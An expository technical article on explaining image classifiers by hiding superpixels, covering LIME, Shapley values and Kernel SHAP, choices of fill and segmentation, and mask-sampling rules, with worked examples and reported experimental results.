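# Realistic perturbations for explaining image classifiers with superpixels

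## How hiding parts of an image explains a classifier's decision

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes an array of pixel values and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. The output does not show which pixels mattered. Perturbation-based explanation identifies the parts of a picture that led to the classifier's answer by hiding some of them, running the classifier again on the altered copy, and comparing the outputs. In an example from XAI Tutorials' *Introduction to Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, greying out the head in a photograph of a parrot lowers a classifier's confidence in its top class from 0.833 to 0.648, while greying out a less important area changes it little or not at all.

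Hiding a single pixel rarely changes the classifier's output, and a 224 by 224 image has about 50,000 pixels, which would produce a list of scores too long to read. Most methods therefore work with superpixels, which *A comprehensive review and new taxonomy on superpixel segmentation* (Barcelos, Belém and colleagues, 2024) defines as regions of similar and connected pixels. A photograph might have a hundred superpixels, such as a patch of sky, a wing or part of a branch.

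An experiment in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) shows how such explanations can help people spot a bad classifier. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing any explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. This kind of explanation could easily reveal the fault because snow occupies regions that one can hide. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the method could not explain a classifier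 that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", because the sepia is in every superpixel.

### LIME step by step

That experiment used LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of one image. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) reports that 21,343 papers had cited LIME by January 2025. The notation below mostly follows *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021), a mathematical analysis of the image version, and the default settings are the ones described there.

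LIME first segments the image $x$ into $d$ superpixels $J_1, \dots, J_d$, so that every pixel belongs to exactly one. The default algorithm, quickshift, treats each pixel as a point with five coordinates (three for colour, two for position) and groups the points around areas where they are dense.

Next it draws a mask, a binary vector $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$ with $z_j = 1$ if superpixel $j$ stays visible and $z_j = 0$ if it is hidden. (Some papers use the opposite convention.) The mask rule is the probability distribution used for this draw. LIME's software flips a fair coin for each superpixel. The rule in the 2016 paper instead draws the number of visible superpixels uniformly, then picks which ones.

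Something must then go into the hidden regions, because a classifier expects a value for every pixel and has no input that means "missing". The replacement pixels are the fill. If $r(x,z)$ is the function that supplies them, the perturbed image $\tilde{x}$ has the pixel values

$$\tilde{x}_u = z_j\, x_u + (1 - z_j)\, r_u(x,z) \qquad \text{for every pixel } u \text{ in } J_j .$$

In the 2016 paper, the fill was grey. The software's default is the mean colour of each superpixel, which keeps a patch of sky blue but turns a face into a flat patch of skin tone. Neither fill depends on $z$, but some more elaborate fills do, because they use the parts of the image that are still visible.

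LIME makes $n$ such images, 1,000 by default, and queries the classifier on each. Let $f$ be the classifier's probability for the class in question, so that the $i$-th query returns $f(\tilde{x}^{(i)})$. Each sample then gets a weight according to how close it is to the original:

$$\pi_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\big(1-\sqrt{1-s_i/d}\,\big)^2}{2\nu^2}\right), \qquad \nu = 0.25,$$

where $s_i$ is the number of hidden superpixels. With a quarter of them hidden the weight is 0.87, with half 0.50 and with three quarters 0.14. The weight depends only on this count, and what the picture looks like plays no part in it.

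Finally LIME fits a linear model with an intercept $\beta_0$ and one coefficient per superpixel, by minimising

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \Big( f(\tilde{x}^{(i)}) - \beta_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{d} \beta_j z^{(i)}_j \Big)^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert^2 .$$

The last term keeps the coefficients small, but it has little effect with 1,000 samples and about 100 superpixels. The coefficient $\beta_j$ is the attribution of superpixel $j$, which measures how much that region contributed to the output. Users normally look at the image with about five superpixels highlighted, those with the highest positive attributions.

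LIME's samples are not very local, despite the "local" in its name. With 100 superpixels, each hidden with probability one half, nearly every sample has between 35 and 65 of them hidden. The classifier therefore almost never receives an image close to the original, and about half of a typical sample is fill. The weights cannot correct this, because they can only favour some of these samples over others.

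Since the masks are random, two runs on the same image give somewhat different coefficients. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that the coefficients converge as the number of samples grows. If all samples are weighted equally, the limit of $\beta_j$ is the average output with superpixel $j$ visible minus the average output with it hidden.

### The Shapley value

Another way of sharing out the credit comes from the theory of cooperative games, where the problem is to divide a joint payoff among the players. Start with every superpixel hidden and reveal them one at a time, in random order, noting how much the output changes at each step. The Shapley value of a superpixel is its average change over all possible orders. Let $v(S)$ be the classifier's output when the superpixels in the set $S$ are visible and the rest hold the fill. Then

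$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\} \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $j$ in a random order. The values always add up to the output for the whole image minus the output with everything hidden. Calculating them exactly takes $2^d$ different masks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes this as generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, so in practice programs sample the orders or the masks.

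For example, a photograph of a bird might be divided into two superpixels, head and body. The classifier's output for the correct class might be 0 with both hidden, 0.6 with only the head visible, 0.2 with only the body visible and 0.9 with both visible. The superpixels can be revealed in two orders. The head adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.65. The body adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.25. The two values sum to 0.9, the output with both superpixels visible.

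An unweighted linear fit to the same four outputs gives the same coefficients. The average output is 0.75 with the head visible and 0.1 with it hidden, a difference of 0.65; for the body, the averages are 0.55 and 0.3. The fit is not exact, though. Its intercept is −0.025 and it predicts 0.875 for the whole image, because showing the head and body together raises the output by 0.1 more than the sum of their separate effects, and a linear model has no term for this interaction.

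LIME's own weights give a different answer for this bird. They all but discard the picture with everything hidden, and the fit then returns 0.7 for the head and 0.3 for the body, which are simply the drops from hiding each region in the otherwise complete picture. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noted that LIME's weights are a heuristic choice and worked out which weights make the regression return Shapley values for any number of superpixels. A mask with $k$ of the $d$ superpixels visible must have the weight

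$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{k}\,k\,(d-k)},$$

which is infinite when $k$ is 0 or $d$. The fit therefore has to reproduce the fully hidden and fully visible outputs exactly. Their method, Kernel SHAP, is LIME's regression with these weights and without the penalty term.

The Shapley value and the unweighted fit agree for two superpixels but can differ for three or more. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, show that the unweighted fit gives the Banzhaf value, which is the equally weighted average of a superpixel's effect over all subsets of the others. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) builds a fast estimator on an equivalence of this kind. With two superpixels there are only two subsets to average over, and both formulas give each a weight of 1/2. But if a classifier outputs 1 when all of three superpixels are visible and 0 otherwise, each superpixel has a Shapley value of 1/3 and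 a Banzhaf value of 1/4. Garreau and Mardaoui found a similar effect in LIME, using a simple detector that outputs 1 when certain pixels of a handwritten digit are lit. When those pixels were spread across $p$ superpixels and the fill was black, each of the $p$ superpixels received a coefficient of about $1/2^{p-1}$. For four superpixels that is 1/8 each, so the coefficients add up to only half of the detector's output.

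### Real images and altered ones

All of these calculations rely on the classifier's outputs on altered pictures. Whether those outputs can be trusted depends on how closely the pictures resemble real ones.

The data distribution is the probability distribution that the classifier's real images come from, and it describes how often each kind of picture occurs. In a collection of bird photographs, parrots on branches are common, parrots on snow are rare, and parrots with a flat grey polygon in place of the head almost never occur.

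The data manifold is the small part of the space of all possible pixel arrays where real images lie. Choosing every pixel at random almost always produces noise. Even the pixel-by-pixel average of two natural images is not a natural image, as *The Mathematical Foundations of Manifold Learning* (2020) points out, so it lies off the manifold. An image from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, consists of 150,528 numbers at the usual size. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) used the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours to estimate that between 26 and 43 numbers would be enough to describe how these images vary. The result depends on how many neighbours the calculation includes, and they call the manifold idea controversial. But their method did well on artificial dog pictures made with at most ten adjustable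 settings, giving an estimate of around ten. Even if the ImageNet figure is several times too low, real images fill very little of the space.

An image is out-of-distribution if it is unlike the images the classifier was trained on. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for images "statistically different from natural examples in the dataset" and applies it to masked and blurred images. Being out-of-distribution is slightly different from being off the manifold, because a real image can also be out-of-distribution, as a chest X-ray is for a bird classifier.

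Training determines how a classifier behaves on images like the training images, but its behaviour on other images is more or less left to chance. Sarpong and Commey call its outputs on those other images extrapolation. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of a classifier that tends to answer "dog" for any picture with many random black pixels. If we black out parts of a dog, the output stays high because of the black pixels, not the parts still visible. Similarly, covering the bird's head with a grey patch both removes the head and adds the patch, so we can't tell how much of the drop from 0.9 to 0.2 is due to each.

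### Every output but one depends on the fill

Of the four outputs in the bird example, only the 0.9 comes from the photograph itself. The other three come from pictures that are partly or wholly fill. Suppose a second fill, a blurred copy of the photograph for instance, gave these outputs instead:

| Visible | Output, first fill | Output, second fill |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.2 |
| Head only | 0.6 | 0.5 |
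| Body only | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| *Shapley value of head* | 0.65 | 0.3 |
| *Shapley value of body* | 0.25 | 0.4 |

The photograph and the classifier are the same in both columns, but the body's score has overtaken the head's. The numbers are invented, but a correct Shapley calculation could produce them. Sarpong and Commey show how the reference affects attributions using a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. With a reference of (0, 0), each input gets half the credit. With a reference of (1, 0), the second input gets all of it because the first has not changed. Both results are correct for their respective references. For tabular data, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) likewise warns that replacing absent values with zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the attributions.

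If a fill happens to resemble the region it replaces, the classifier's output hardly changes, and an important superpixel gets an attribution near zero. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) tried eight simple colour fills in LIME on a photograph of a band-aid, and LIME never ranked the band-aid as the most important superpixel.

The mask rule and the fill determine the perturbation distribution, which is the probability distribution over the altered pictures that the classifier receives. In the bird example, coin-flip masks and one fixed fill give four pictures, each with probability 1/4. An image with 72 superpixels has about $5 \times 10^{21}$ possible masks, of which LIME tries a thousand. Changing either the mask rule or the fill can bring the altered pictures closer to the data distribution. A mask rule that hides only a few superpixels leaves most of the photograph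 intact regardless of the fill, and a good enough fill can make a picture plausible even when it replaces half of the image.

The fill may also be random. Some versions of the anchors method, which looks for a set of superpixels that is enough to keep the predicted class, copy the fill from other photographs. An inpainting model, a network that fills in missing parts of an image, can often do so in several ways. One mask then corresponds to many images, and $v(S)$ becomes the classifier's average output over them.

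## Choosing the regions and which of them to hide together

A mask hides or keeps each superpixel as a whole. If one superpixel contains both a dog's ear and part of the sofa behind it, changing the mask rule or the fill cannot show which of the two mattered to the classifier.

### How the algorithms draw regions

Quickshift first estimates how densely other pixels cluster around each pixel in colour and position. It then links each pixel to the nearest one with a higher density and cuts every link longer than a set maximum distance. The remaining links form trees that lead to local peaks in density, and each tree is a superpixel. The user sets the maximum distance, and the number of superpixels then depends on the image. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2024) needed a maximum distance of 8.7 to obtain 50 superpixels from a photograph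 of a hyena, and 3.6 to obtain 200.

SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering) divides a picture into roughly the number of regions the user requests. It places that many centres across the picture, assigns each pixel to the closest centre in colour and position, and moves each centre to the average of its pixels. It repeats the last two steps until the centres settle. A compactness setting controls how much position matters relative to colour. High values give blocks of similar size, while low values let the regions follow colour edges more closely.

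Regions that follow the picture's content seem to give better explanations. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) compared SLIC with a 7 by 7 grid on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three classifiers. They covered each picture step by step, once starting with the pixels of lowest attribution and once with those of highest, and subtracted the average class probability in the second run from that in the first. A good explanation gives a large difference. With LIME's linear fit, moving from the grid to 49 SLIC superpixels raised the difference from 15.0 to 17.4 percentage points. Replacing LIME's formula with three others on the same grid had less effect, with differences between 14.6 and 15.8 points.

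Quickshift and SLIC do not identify objects. *LIMEcraft* (2021) notes that different objects sometimes end up in one superpixel, and that slight noise in the image can change the superpixels and therefore the explanation. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019) found, in a case study with biological images, that the parts LIME highlighted varied strongly with the superpixel algorithm. The parts highlighted using quickshift agreed least with the areas a human had marked, and those using compact watershed, which grows regions outward from seed points, agreed most. This ranking is a valid measure of explanation quality only if the classifier relies on what the human marked.

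Regions can also come from a large segmentation model such as Segment Anything (SAM), a neural network trained on a very large collection of images to outline whatever lies at a given point. Its segments can contain several colours, so a person in a red shirt and blue trousers can be one segment, where quickshift would make several. *Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) uses these segments in LIME and calls the method DSEG-LIME. The method prompts SAM at a grid of 32 by 32 points and discards segments smaller than 500 pixels. It arranges overlapping segments in a tree, with a person above the person's clothing, for instance, and uses only the top level. Leftover pixels go to the nearest segment. This procedure gave about 21 regions per image. A user can then split the highest-scoring regions into their parts and run LIME again, so that a car becomes doors and a windscreen. Sun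 and colleagues had used SAM's segments with Shapley values in 2023.

On 100 ImageNet photographs, hiding the regions that LIME highlighted changed the predicted class 72 times with SAM's segments, 39 times with SLIC and 33 times with quickshift. Knab and colleagues had tuned the older algorithms to give similar numbers of regions, but SAM's highlighted regions were somewhat larger, which may account for part of the gap. SAM's advantage mostly disappeared when they kept only the highlighted regions, which preserved the class 77 times with SAM, 74 with SLIC and 79 with watershed. In a study with 87 online participants, explanations built on SAM scored 4.16 out of 5, and the next best algorithm scored 3.25. But the participants judged by intuition and the predicted class, so their ratings measure how sensible the highlighted regions looked, and a bad classifier's real reasons may not look sensible.

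### How fine the regions should be

A few large regions are easy to name and take little compute to score, but they mix a small clue with everything around it. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, show this problem with scanned pages from RVL-CDIP, a standard collection in which many documents carry an identification code that reveals their class. Earlier work had found that classifiers rely on these codes. Telnoff and colleagues ran LIME on 60 pages with one region per block of text, located by text-recognition software, and the code was the most important region on 15 of them. With SLIC superpixels, the code was among the top five regions on only 5 of those 15 pages. On the other 10, its average rank was about 39, because SLIC had merged the code with the blank paper around it.

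Making every region smaller brings a different problem. The linear fit then has more coefficients to estimate from the same number of queries, and repeated runs agree less. Telnoff and colleagues measured this with the rank correlation between runs, which is 1 when the regions always come out in the same order:

| Regions | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 |
| Text blocks only | 0.933 |
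| Text blocks plus 10 × 10 grid | 0.763 |
| Text blocks plus 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 |
| SLIC | 0.792 |
| Quickshift | 0.432 |

The text blocks did well on both counts because they were few and because one of them happened to fit the clue. They would not have revealed that a classifier relied on a ruled line in the margin, which belongs to no text block. Similarly, DSEG-LIME's 500-pixel threshold means that a mark smaller than about 22 by 22 pixels can never be a region of its own, even after the user splits the larger regions. The user has to choose the regions before knowing what the classifier uses, so it is safer to explain an important decision with more than one segmentation.

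### When an object covers several superpixels

Small regions are also a problem because LIME hides each superpixel independently with probability 1/2. A dog that covers $k$ superpixels is completely hidden in only a share $2^{-k}$ of the samples on average. With 1,000 samples, that is about 31 for $k = 5$ and about 1 for $k = 10$. For $k = 10$, there is a 38% chance that no sample hides the whole dog. Nearly all the samples meant to show the effect of removing the dog therefore still show part of it.

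This matters most when the evidence is redundant, meaning that several parts of the object would each be enough for the classifier. Suppose its output is 1 as long as any of the $k$ superpixels is visible, and 0 otherwise. With superpixel $j$ visible, the output is always 1. With $j$ hidden, it falls to 0 only if the other $k-1$ are hidden too. In an unweighted fit with unlimited samples, the coefficient is the difference between the two averages:

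$$\beta_j = 1 - \left(1 - 2^{-(k-1)}\right) = \frac{1}{2^{k-1}} .$$

| $k$ | Samples in 1,000 without the object | Coefficient of each superpixel | Typical sampling error with 1,000 samples | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 31 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

For ten superpixels, the coefficients are as small as the random error. They add up to only 0.02, although the classifier responds only to the object. The coefficients for Garreau and Mardaoui's digit detector, which responded only when all of its superpixels were visible, shrank at the same rate. LIME's weights make the problem slightly worse because they favour samples with fewer superpixels hidden. The Shapley value avoids this shrinkage because it gives equal total weight to every number of visible superpixels, including very small numbers. Larger regions also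 avoid it. If a single SAM segment covers the whole dog, then $k = 1$ and half of all samples hide the dog.

Both this failure and its opposite occur with real photographs. Rashid and colleagues divided a picture of an indigo bunting into 84 superpixels and filled the hidden ones with their mean colours. Most of the outputs stayed near the top of the range, apparently because enough of the bird always remained visible. For other photographs, divided into 200 superpixels, nearly all the outputs were close to 0 because the classifier no longer recognised anything with half of the superpixels hidden. In both cases the outputs hardly vary, so a linear fit gives nearly uniform coefficients.

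### Too few samples or the wrong masks

More samples make repeated runs of LIME agree more closely, but they do not reduce the error from the mask rule. With 100,000 samples instead of 1,000, the random error in the last row of the table would fall from 0.002 to 0.0002, but the coefficient would still be 0.002, so the explanation would still give the object almost no credit.

Pihlgren and Främling varied the masks and the number of samples separately, which makes it possible to tell the two errors apart. One of their mask rules was LIME's coin flip. The other began with masks that hide a single region or leave a single region visible, then went on to pairs, and so on. These are the scores for Kernel SHAP's regression, in percentage points:

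| Masks | 50 samples | 400 samples | 4,000 or 8,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 6.8 | 22.3 | 24.0 |
| Nearly all or nearly none hidden | 13.3 | 17.3 | 18.8 |

With 50 samples, the coin flips do badly because the regression has about as many unknowns as samples. Most of that error is gone by 400 samples, but a gap of about 5 points between the rows remains even with thousands of samples, so it must come from the masks themselves. However, the score may favour coin flips, since much of the test also uses pictures with large parts covered.

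Some remedies address only the sampling error. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, measured how far LIME's 20 highest-ranked superpixels overlapped between runs, as the number in both lists divided by the number in at least one. The overlap was only about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples. They attribute this to the sample weights. In their formula, a sample with $s$ hidden superpixels has weight $e^{-s/\sigma^2}$, so for $\sigma = 0.25$ and 20 superpixels, a sample with half of them hidden has a weight of about $10^{-70}$. The samples then have almost no influence on the fit, and the penalty term pulls all the coefficients towards zero. This diagnosis depends on the distance used, because with the cosine distance that LIME's software applies to the masks, the same sample has a weight of 0.50.

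Their remedy is to drop the weights and draw more of the masks that would have received high weights. Each superpixel stays visible with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-1/\sigma^2}} .$$

Tan and colleagues prove that this version, GLIME-Binomial, converges to the same coefficients as LIME with their weights, and they report stable results with 200 to 400 samples. But stability is a weak test here. At $\sigma = 0.25$ the formula hides a superpixel about once in 9 million draws. A run of 2,048 samples on an image with 50 superpixels involves only about 100,000 draws, so it would almost certainly consist of 2,048 copies of the original photograph. Two such runs agree perfectly because neither contains any information about the regions. At $\sigma = 1$, the chance of hiding a superpixel is 0.27, and an object covering five of them disappears in 1.4 samples per thousand instead of 31. For redundant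 evidence, this is a step in the wrong direction. (The same framework also allows perturbations without masks, such as noise added to every pixel.)

Rashid and colleagues instead vary the proportion of superpixels hidden from sample to sample. For each sample they draw a number $q$ uniformly between 0 and 1, then keep each superpixel with probability $q$. Every number of visible superpixels is then equally likely, as under the rule in the original 2016 LIME paper. An object covering ten superpixels is completely hidden in one sample out of 11 on average. On 150 ImageNet photographs, the classifier's outputs covered a much wider range than with coin flips, and the coefficients differed more from one another.

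Two things limit the gain. First, the method multiplies each sample's weight by a correction that restores the proportions of the coin flips. With 100 superpixels, the correction is about 8 for a sample with 50 visible and about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ for one with 20 visible. The coefficients therefore converge to LIME's own, and the samples without the object again have almost no influence. Rashid and colleagues mention the option of weighting all numbers of visible superpixels equally, but they did not try it. Second, even without the correction, a sample that hides all ten superpixels of the object usually comes from a small $q$. On average, it also hides 92% of the background, so the picture is nearly blank and provides little information about how the classifier would respond to the same scene without the dog.

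### Masks that follow the picture

To remove an object and keep its surroundings, a mask rule has to treat neighbouring superpixels as a group. Shi, Zhang and Fan (2020), in *A Modified Perturbed Sampling Method for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanation*, build a graph that links every two superpixels that touch. Their samples come from groups of one, two or three superpixels that all touch each other. According to their description, they keep the group visible and hide the rest of the picture.

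On six photographs, the linear fit explained between 89% and 99% of the variance in the outputs, against 35% to 74% for LIME. For a chameleon that the classifier recognised with probability 0.99, LIME's fit predicted an impossible 1.63 and the new one 0.98. The runtime fell by between a third and 60%. If each fit was scored on its own samples, as in LIME's software, some of the improvement is automatic, since there is less variation to fit when each sample shows at most three superpixels. The rule also gives redundant evidence full credit, because each part of the object can trigger recognition on its own. But a classifier that needs four parts together would not respond to any sample. Hiding small groups instead of showing them would reverse both effects.

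Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar (2025), in *MindfulLIME*, do hide neighbours together. Their procedure contains no randomness:

1. It hides each superpixel on its own and queries the classifier.
2. If the probability of the class stays above a threshold, it keeps the sample. Otherwise it discards the sample and removes that superpixel from the graph.
3. It extends each kept sample by hiding one more superpixel next to the last, and applies the same threshold, up to a chosen depth of two, three or four levels.

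The threshold for each disease is the classifier's average probability on the cases it detects correctly. It ranges from 0.16 for atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) to 0.79 for pneumothorax (air around the lung). In tests on 200 chest X-rays, ten runs always gave identical explanations because the method involves no randomness. With all three segmentation algorithms tried, the highlighted regions were closer than LIME's to the areas that radiologists had marked. With 49 superpixels and two levels, the method needed 173 samples and took 14.5 seconds, while LIME took 11.6 seconds for 1,000 samples. With 158 superpixels and four levels, the method needed 17,836 samples and took 29 minutes.

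The threshold is meant to filter out unrealistic images, on the assumption that low confidence indicates out-of-distribution input. But a classifier's confidence should also drop when a mask hides the evidence for its prediction. A perfectly realistic X-ray of the same patient without the disease would fall below the threshold too. If hiding one superpixel is enough to push the probability below the threshold, that superpixel is visible in every remaining sample, so the regression cannot estimate its effect. The filter therefore discards the most informative samples along with the unrealistic ones. Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar's comparison with radiologists does not show how often this happens, because it does not measure which regions the classifier depends on.

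Another approach keeps the masks but changes how much each sample counts. Under LIME's weights, filling a patch of clear sky with a flat colour counts as much as filling a face. *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers* (Kleinlein, Hepburn and colleagues, 2022) instead uses weights based on MS-SSIM, which compares the structure of two images at several scales and roughly follows human judgements of similarity. It also replaces LIME's flat fills with noise, blur or a change of contrast, which occur in real photographs.

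The first test used a toy problem with two input variables, where it was possible to sample from something close to the true data distribution. As the samples got closer to that distribution, the fitted line got closer to one trained on real data. No such reference was available for images, so the second test compared explanations of a classifier's decisions on 25 pictures with explanations of its decisions on distorted copies. The average difference between the two was always smaller with MS-SSIM weights than with LIME's. Matching the fill to the distortion, for example using blur to explain a blurred picture, helped with LIME's weights but not consistently with MS-SSIM weights.

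Similar pictures should get similar explanations, but those explanations can still be wrong. The measure here is the squared difference between attributions, so shrinking all attributions also improves the score. Weighting can also only favour samples that have already been drawn. Kleinlein and colleagues still draw their masks by coin flips, so for an object covering ten superpixels, their weighting could favour only about one sample in a thousand.

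## Grey, black and blurred fills, and classifiers adapted to missing regions

The simplest way to replace hidden superpixels is a fixed fill, such as a single colour, a blurred copy or random noise. Every fixed fill leaves some information about the region in place and adds something that was not in the photograph:

| Fixed fill | What remains of the region | What the fill adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black or grey | Its outline | A flat patch with sharp edges |
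| Mean colour of the superpixel | Its outline and average colour | A flat patch, often with softer edges |
| Blur | Its large shapes and colours | An out-of-focus area |
| Random noise | Its outline | A fine-grained texture |
| Shuffled pixels | Its outline and all its colours | A scrambled texture |

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, measured how well several fills remove an object. They took 1,000 photographs of birds, located the bird in each with a segmentation network and filled exactly that area. They then recorded how often a standard ImageNet classifier still gave the correct class:

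| Fill in the bird's place | Correct class |
|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Output of an inpainting model | 8.9% |
| Noise | 4.4% |

Blur did worst because it preserves colours and large shapes, which can leave evidence even when it covers everything. When 2,000 photographs that another classifier had recognised correctly were blurred entirely, the average probability for the correct class was still 0.32, compared with 0.001 for a random guess. Shapley values exclude the output that remains when every region is hidden, so with blur they would not attribute an average of 0.32 to any region.

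A low score in the bird test does not by itself make a fill good. Some accuracy should remain even after a perfect removal, because the background also carries evidence. A bird on open water, for example, is more likely to be a duck than a wren. Accuracy alone cannot show whether noise scored lowest because it erased the bird more thoroughly or because it interfered with the classifier's use of the background.

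### Why a region that matches its fill scores zero

For a very simple classifier, one can calculate exactly how the fill affects LIME's attributions. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of the pixel values,

$$f(x) = \sum_u w_u x_u ,$$

and let $r_u$ be the fixed fill at pixel $u$. If $u$ belongs to superpixel $J_j$, its value in the perturbed image is

$$\tilde{x}_u = z_j x_u + (1 - z_j)\, r_u = r_u + z_j (x_u - r_u).$$

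Putting this into $f$ and grouping the pixels by superpixel gives

$$f(\tilde{x}) = \sum_u w_u r_u + \sum_{j=1}^{d} z_j \sum_{u \in J_j} w_u (x_u - r_u).$$

The first term is the output with everything hidden, which is the same for every mask. The rest is a linear function of the mask, which is exactly what LIME fits. The regression can therefore match every sample without error, whatever weights the samples have, by choosing

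$$\beta_j = \sum_{u \in J_j} w_u (x_u - r_u).$$

Garreau and Mardaoui gave a longer derivation of this result, calculating the limits of the averages that enter the regression. They also proved that the regression has only one solution in the limit. The Shapley value is the same sum, because revealing superpixel $j$ changes the output by this amount regardless of what else is visible.

The attribution thus depends on the difference between the region and its fill. For example, if a superpixel has a uniform brightness of 0.8, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and its pixel weights add up to 1, its coefficient is 0.8 with a black fill, 0.3 with a mid-grey fill and −0.2 with a white fill. The coefficient is 0 with LIME's default fill, which is the superpixel's own mean colour.

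The default fill has a more general blind spot. If all the pixels in a superpixel have the same weight $w$, then

$$\beta_j = w \sum_{u \in J_j} (x_u - \bar{x}_j) = 0,$$

where $\bar{x}_j$ is the superpixel's mean, because the deviations from a mean always cancel out. However large $w$ is, the region gets no credit. If such a classifier recognises the sea by its average blueness, LIME with its default fill cannot reveal it. A black fill has a blind spot for black regions instead. Garreau and Mardaoui applied a linear classifier with its largest weights in the lower right corner to a handwritten digit. The superpixel in that corner was already black, so its coefficient was zero.

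Neural networks are not linear, but the formula still captures part of LIME's behaviour on them. Garreau and Mardaoui replaced the weights $w_u$ with the network's gradients, averaged along a straight path from the photograph to the fully filled image. The gradients measure how strongly the output responds to each pixel. They then compared the formula's five highest superpixels with LIME's, using the same overlap measure that Tan and colleagues used to compare runs of LIME. For three large networks the overlap was between 0.35 and 0.43, where chance would give about 0.05. For a tiny network with one hidden layer it was 0.99.

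The band-aid experiment by Lindl and colleagues shows how hard it is to find a fill colour that works in every case. They tried eight fills. Four were black and the mean colours of the superpixel itself, its neighbours and the whole image. The other four were medians over the image border, the neighbours or all the superpixels. All eight failed, although the network's gradients suggested that the band-aid mattered. According to Lindl and colleagues, such fills fail when the fill is close to the original colour or when the superpixel's shape reveals what was in it. They chose this photograph because LIME's default had failed on it, so the experiment does not show how common the problem is.

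### Patches that look like something else

A fill that contrasts with the region avoids the first problem but can introduce false evidence. Agarwal and Nguyen ran LIME with a grey fill on 200 photographs, using 500 samples for each. The classifier's top class was jigsaw puzzle, maze or hen-of-the-wood (a frilly grey mushroom) for about 20.5% of these 100,000 samples. If predictions had been spread evenly over the 1,000 classes, these three would have received 0.3%.

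These answers are reasonable for pictures full of irregular grey pieces, but they make the samples nearly useless for explaining the prediction "dog", because the probability of "dog" is close to zero whichever superpixels are visible. In one photograph of a freight car, the probability of the correct class fell from 0.832 to 0.003 when grey superpixels covered the background but left the car visible. Even a single grey square outside the box around the object changed the probability by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.04 when an inpainting model filled the square.

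Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call this problem missingness bias, a systematic change in the outputs caused by how a region is hidden rather than by the loss of its content. They covered 16 by 16 pixel squares of ImageNet photographs in black and ran ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which processes a picture by sliding small filters across it. Its predictions shifted towards maze, crossword puzzle and carton. By the time a quarter of the picture was black, most predictions had little to do with the original content. The predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant squares were covered first.

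LIME's explanations therefore depended heavily on the fill colour. Jain and colleagues explained the same predictions with eight different fill colours and compared the highest-ranked regions for all 28 pairs of colours. The explanations agreed barely more than random ones would.

The shape of the hidden regions also matters, and superpixels seem to distort the results less than squares. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) measured ResNet-50's average accuracy as they gradually covered pictures in black. With squares, accuracy averaged 0.18 when they covered them in random order and 0.34 when they started with the most important parts of the picture. Scattered black squares therefore did more damage than covering the object itself, probably because they make the picture look like a crossword. With quickshift superpixels,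 the averages were 0.40 for random order and 0.12 for most important first, as one would expect if the content mattered most.

### A fill with a physical meaning

On radar images, a plain dark fill can look like water, because calm water sends little of a satellite's radar signal back and so appears dark. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (Schlegel and Hänsch, 2026) compares fills and region shapes on such images, for a network that labels every pixel as flood water or background. Schlegel and Hänsch replaced one region at a time and measured how far the water probability fell in the rest of the area the network had labelled as water. A region's score is positive if it supported the prediction and negative if it counted against it.

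| Fill | Resulting explanation |
|---|---|
| Darkest value in the data | Background appears more important than water in every type of scene |
| Mean of background pixels | Water supports the prediction in some types of scene and counts against it in others |
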